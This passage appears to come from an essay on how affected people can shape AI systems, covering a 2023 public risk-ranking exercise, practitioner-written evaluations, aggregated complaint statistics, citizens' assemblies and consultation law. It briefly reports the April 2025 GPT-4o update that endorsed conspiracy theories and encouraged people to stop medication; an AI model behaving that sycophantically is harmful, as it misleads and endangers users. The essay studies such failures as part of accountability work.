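In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, the participants spent two weeks ranking statements on a website and adding their own. The top-ranked statement was about avoiding overreliance on systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Concerns about overbearing regulation came last. Six participants then discussed the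 results with OpenAI at a roundtable.

OpenAI had agreed to attend the roundtable and to "consider and respond to" the report. It hadn't offered to change any particular rule or product, so no decision depended on the ranking.

The exercise did better at recording what people wanted. The organisers published their findings and six recommendations, including monitoring a model's effects after release, testing for overreliance and sharing data on how people use AI. Participants ranked the risks but the organisers wrote the recommendations, so it would have been worth asking participants whether the recommendations followed from what they had said. Participants also clearly wanted regulation, which OpenAI could support or oppose but not enact.

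The organisers' account ends with the recommendations and lists nothing that OpenAI changed or refused. OpenAI has since done some of what they suggested. In 2025, for example, it published figures on what people use ChatGPT for and a study of how a chatbot's design affects users emotionally. But two years had passed, and it had other reasons to do both, including press coverage and its own researchers' interests. To show that the 2023 participants had influence, OpenAI would need to name a decision and the recommendation that led to it.

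OpenAI's commitment did not let participants delay or stop a release. The exercise was consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It wasn't necessarily participation-washing, because the organisers stated openly how little OpenAI had promised. It would become participation-washing if the company cited the 1,000 participants as evidence that the public approved of its safety work.

### Evaluations written by the people affected

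A company can adopt a community's rule and still release a system that breaks it, so affected people also need ways to check the system itself. One way is to write the test. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) did this with American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice brings together people who were harmed and those who harmed them to repair the damage without relying on punishment. Practitioners of transformative justice also look at the social conditions that led to the harm.

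The researchers interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience. They then presented their findings to six of the nine for correction and gave them a short introduction to AI. In three groups, the practitioners imagined how technology might help them mediate a conflict. They wanted help with agendas, educational material, records and statistics for funders, and with their own reflection after difficult sessions. None of the tasks the researchers drew from this involves a chatbot talking directly to the people in a dispute.

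The researchers derived six principles from the interviews and the group session, such as "Violence creates more violence", and turned them into 12 questions about a model's answer. One is whether the answer avoids language that people could experience as violent, including "punishment" and "need to". Another is whether it recognises when the courts or a university office would make things worse, and helps find an alternative. Under the plan, annotators choose between pairs of answers, rate each answer on every question from 1 to 5 and highlight the words that justify the rating. The researchers judge the annotators by comparing their ratings with those of specialists in the field. Each model answers each prompt ten times, because one good answer could be luck.

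The researchers were still collecting material for the prompts when they wrote the paper, so it contains no results for any model. The models they planned to test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but the researchers can ask newer models the same questions.

Such a test can catch faults that a general benchmark would score as good behaviour. Many developers would approve if a chatbot told a student to report a classmate to the university, but these practitioners might consider it a serious mistake. Because the test runs before anyone relies on the model, it can reveal such mistakes before they harm anyone.

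A test based on prompts will miss problems that the prompts don't cover, and it can't show what happens after a practitioner follows the advice. The practitioners also speak for the people in their sessions, whose views may differ. Someone in immediate danger might prefer a chatbot that says "You need to leave now" to one that avoids telling people what to do.

Whoever combines the ratings also has a lot of power. A model that scores 4.5 on eleven questions and 1 on the question about courts averages 4.2, which beats a model that scores 4 on everything. If practitioners consider the courts question essential, they should set a minimum score for it. The researchers plan to use the results to choose a model for the practitioners, preferring the simplest one that meets their needs. The test can influence that choice, but it gives practitioners no control over the companies that make the models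 unless those companies agree to run the test and act on it.

### Turning complaints into evidence

Other faults appear only in use. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when a chatbot's response didn't fit the situation. The participants recorded what they were trying to do, what went wrong and how they reacted. They mostly described unexpected responses, failed tasks and social awkwardness, not abstract violations of ethics. Some proposed deliberately not using the chatbot as a response to misalignment, which would appear in a company's records only as an absence of messages. Diaries capture context well, but 12 people from the researchers' own academic networks are unlikely to come across a rare harm.

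Large numbers of users can expose a fault quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the case to argue that individual reports can reveal problems that a developer's tests miss. But this fault affected almost all users and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so it attracted more attention than a translator that gets doses wrong in a language with few speakers would.

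Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to catch such cases. An administrator combines people's reports about one system, and certain patterns in the reports lead to action. Databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, and bug bounties deal with faults one at a time. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for AI that met their full definition.

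The administrator can be the developer, a customer or an outside body. A developer can fix faults fastest, but it can also hide the reports. An outside body can publish them but may have no power to change the software. In one example, a hospital collects reports from staff who use AI to write up appointments, learns that the software makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, and tells both the vendor and its doctors. The hospital would still miss errors that staff overlook, unless patients can read their notes and report errors too.

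A large number of complaints from one group doesn't prove that the system treats the group badly, because some groups complain more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what the numbers can prove. They start with the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. They then divide by *b*, the most by which the group's number of reports per harmful event could exceed the average:

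relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ *b*

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If speakers of a dialect are 1 per cent of a platform's users and send 20 per cent of the complaints about deleted posts, they complain 20 times as often as the average user. If they are at most four times as likely as average to complain about a wrongful deletion, the filter wrongly deletes their posts at least five times as often as average. If a popular account has made them 20 times as likely to complain, their relative risk is 1, and the complaints are not evidence that the filter harms them more than average.

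The method can also miss a group that rarely complains. People who are harmed at twice the average rate but report it half as often will send an average number of complaints per person. The administrator can't calculate *b* from the complaints alone and has to estimate it, perhaps by asking a random sample of people whose posts the filter deleted whether they complained.

An administrator who checks the figures every day will eventually see an alarming pattern by chance. The researchers used sequential tests, which limit the risk of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. They tried the tests on reports of vaccine side effects and on mortgage decisions, where earlier research had already identified the groups that fared worse. The tests found those groups with only a fraction of the data. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but they are harder to apply to language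 technology because, while a health agency can work out who received a vaccine, a chatbot company may not know how many of its users speak a dialect, and some speakers would not want it to know.

Public posts are easier to collect. Dai and colleagues showed that posts on a ChatGPT forum could have revealed users' growing emotional attachment by October 2024. But they applied the method afterwards, so nobody saw the signal at the time. Posts about programming with ChatGPT declined over time, and the researchers think this may be because such use had become routine. People could also stop posting about a harm once they had grown used to it.

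None of these methods obliges a developer to act. The proposal for aggregated reporting comes closest, because the administrator decides in advance which patterns call for action. A platform could promise, for example, to suspend its filter for a dialect if the estimated relative risk rose above 3, and an outsider could check whether it kept the promise.

### Citizens' assemblies and the Citizens' Track

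Most of the projects described so far ended when the money or the researchers' interest ran out. A standing body can ask a year later what happened to its advice, and it can consider questions that no single company should settle. Birhane and colleagues argue that consultations run by private organisations can't replace democratic politics, because citizens have a right to hold public decision-makers to account, while people take part in a company's consultation only at its invitation.

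In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it over several meetings and write recommendations. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introducing an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, that American demand for AI regulation has surged but that polls show only broadly which proposals people would accept. An assembly can work through the details. In 2024, while Tang was minister, Taiwan held an online assembly of about 450 people on false information, including scam advertisements that used AI-made likenesses of celebrities. Later that year the legislature passed a law making platforms responsible for checking such advertisements. Since the government was already under pressure to act, the assembly probably influenced the content of the law more than the decision to pass one.

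Politicians can still ignore an assembly. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them at once, and the government weakened others later. But because his promise and the 150 members' proposals were public, anyone could see what he had dropped.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to have the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance draw on local community assemblies and global deliberation among citizens. The campaign launched a white paper around the dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva and later that month published recommendations for the next meeting. In September it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation.

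The campaign could bring in people whom national assemblies and companies' surveys leave out, such as chatbot users in Lagos or Manila. But governments don't have to accept its recommendations, and the UN dialogue can't bind them or the developers. An assembly in Manila would have to persuade participants in the dialogue, who would have to persuade a government to regulate a company that is probably American or Chinese. Assemblies that also sent recommendations to a local hospital or school board might see results sooner.

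### Does any law require consultation?

European Union and US federal law appear to contain no general duty to consult affected people about a language model's goals and values. The EU's data protection law comes closest. An organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must assess the risks and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Under official guidance, it should document its reasons if it goes against those views or decides not to ask, but it doesn't have to publish them. The duty is also about personal data, so a hospital could ask patients how it should store their letters without asking which translation errors they would tolerate.

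The EU's AI Act relies more on reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Individuals can also complain to the authorities if they believe someone has broken the Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting can reveal harms that regulators hadn't thought to look for, though it can be costly to set up and run. These rules may uncover a harm after it happens, but they give affected people no part in choosing the system's goals.

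Workers often have stronger rights than the public does. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. A call centre that wanted software to transcribe and score its employees' conversations would have to negotiate with their representatives, who could refuse. The callers would have no such power, even though the software would transcribe their words too.

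A broader legal duty might produce more participation-washing. Sloane and colleagues report that when cities require participation workshops before granting a planning permit, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people say. The law could guard against this by requiring a response to participants as well as a meeting with them. US federal agencies must respond to significant public comments on a proposed regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they don't. Under a similar rule, large chatbot developers could still reject a request, but they would have to give a reason that stood up to scrutiny.

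### Is limited consultation better than nothing?

Several people interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended modest consultation. One admitted that "participatory" might mean only two hours of someone's time but argued that this was better than no participation. Participation can indeed have some benefit without giving people much power. American companies involved office workers in design in the 1970s and 1980s for efficiency, and Birhane and colleagues accept that consumers got somewhat better products, even though the participants gained little power. The people who complained about GPT-4o in 2025 had no formal power, but they got a harmful update withdrawn within about a week.

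Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation is worse than none. It can exploit the people who give their time, strengthen whoever already dominates a community, or replace something better. A platform that held a two-hour workshop with speakers of a dialect may tell a regulator that it has consulted them and needs no outside oversight.

Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that they had influence. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a decision more after hearing others' experiences, even though their votes had no effect on it. The 2023 constitution experiment provides better evidence. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the model trained on the company's principles and was about as capable. But the experiment compared only one model of each kind, and its participants were a cross-section of Americans, not a group the model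 had harmed.

A fairer test would give two teams the same filter and budget. One team would spend part of its budget consulting the dialect's speakers, and the other would spend that part on more test data or another engineer. Speakers who had advised neither team would then judge both filters on new posts, without knowing which was which. Repeating this for several dialects would show whether any difference was more than luck. If filters from the teams that consulted speakers removed 7 per cent of innocent posts and the others removed 10 per cent, with no more abuse getting through, the consultation would have improved the product.

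Such a result would justify the workshop as a way of gathering knowledge. It wouldn't satisfy people who believe they have a right to share in the decision, and it wouldn't show whether the workshop had replaced something stronger. To find out, researchers could check whether the company cited the workshop when it argued against oversight. They could also tell the participants a year later what the company had done with their advice, and ask whether they would take part again.
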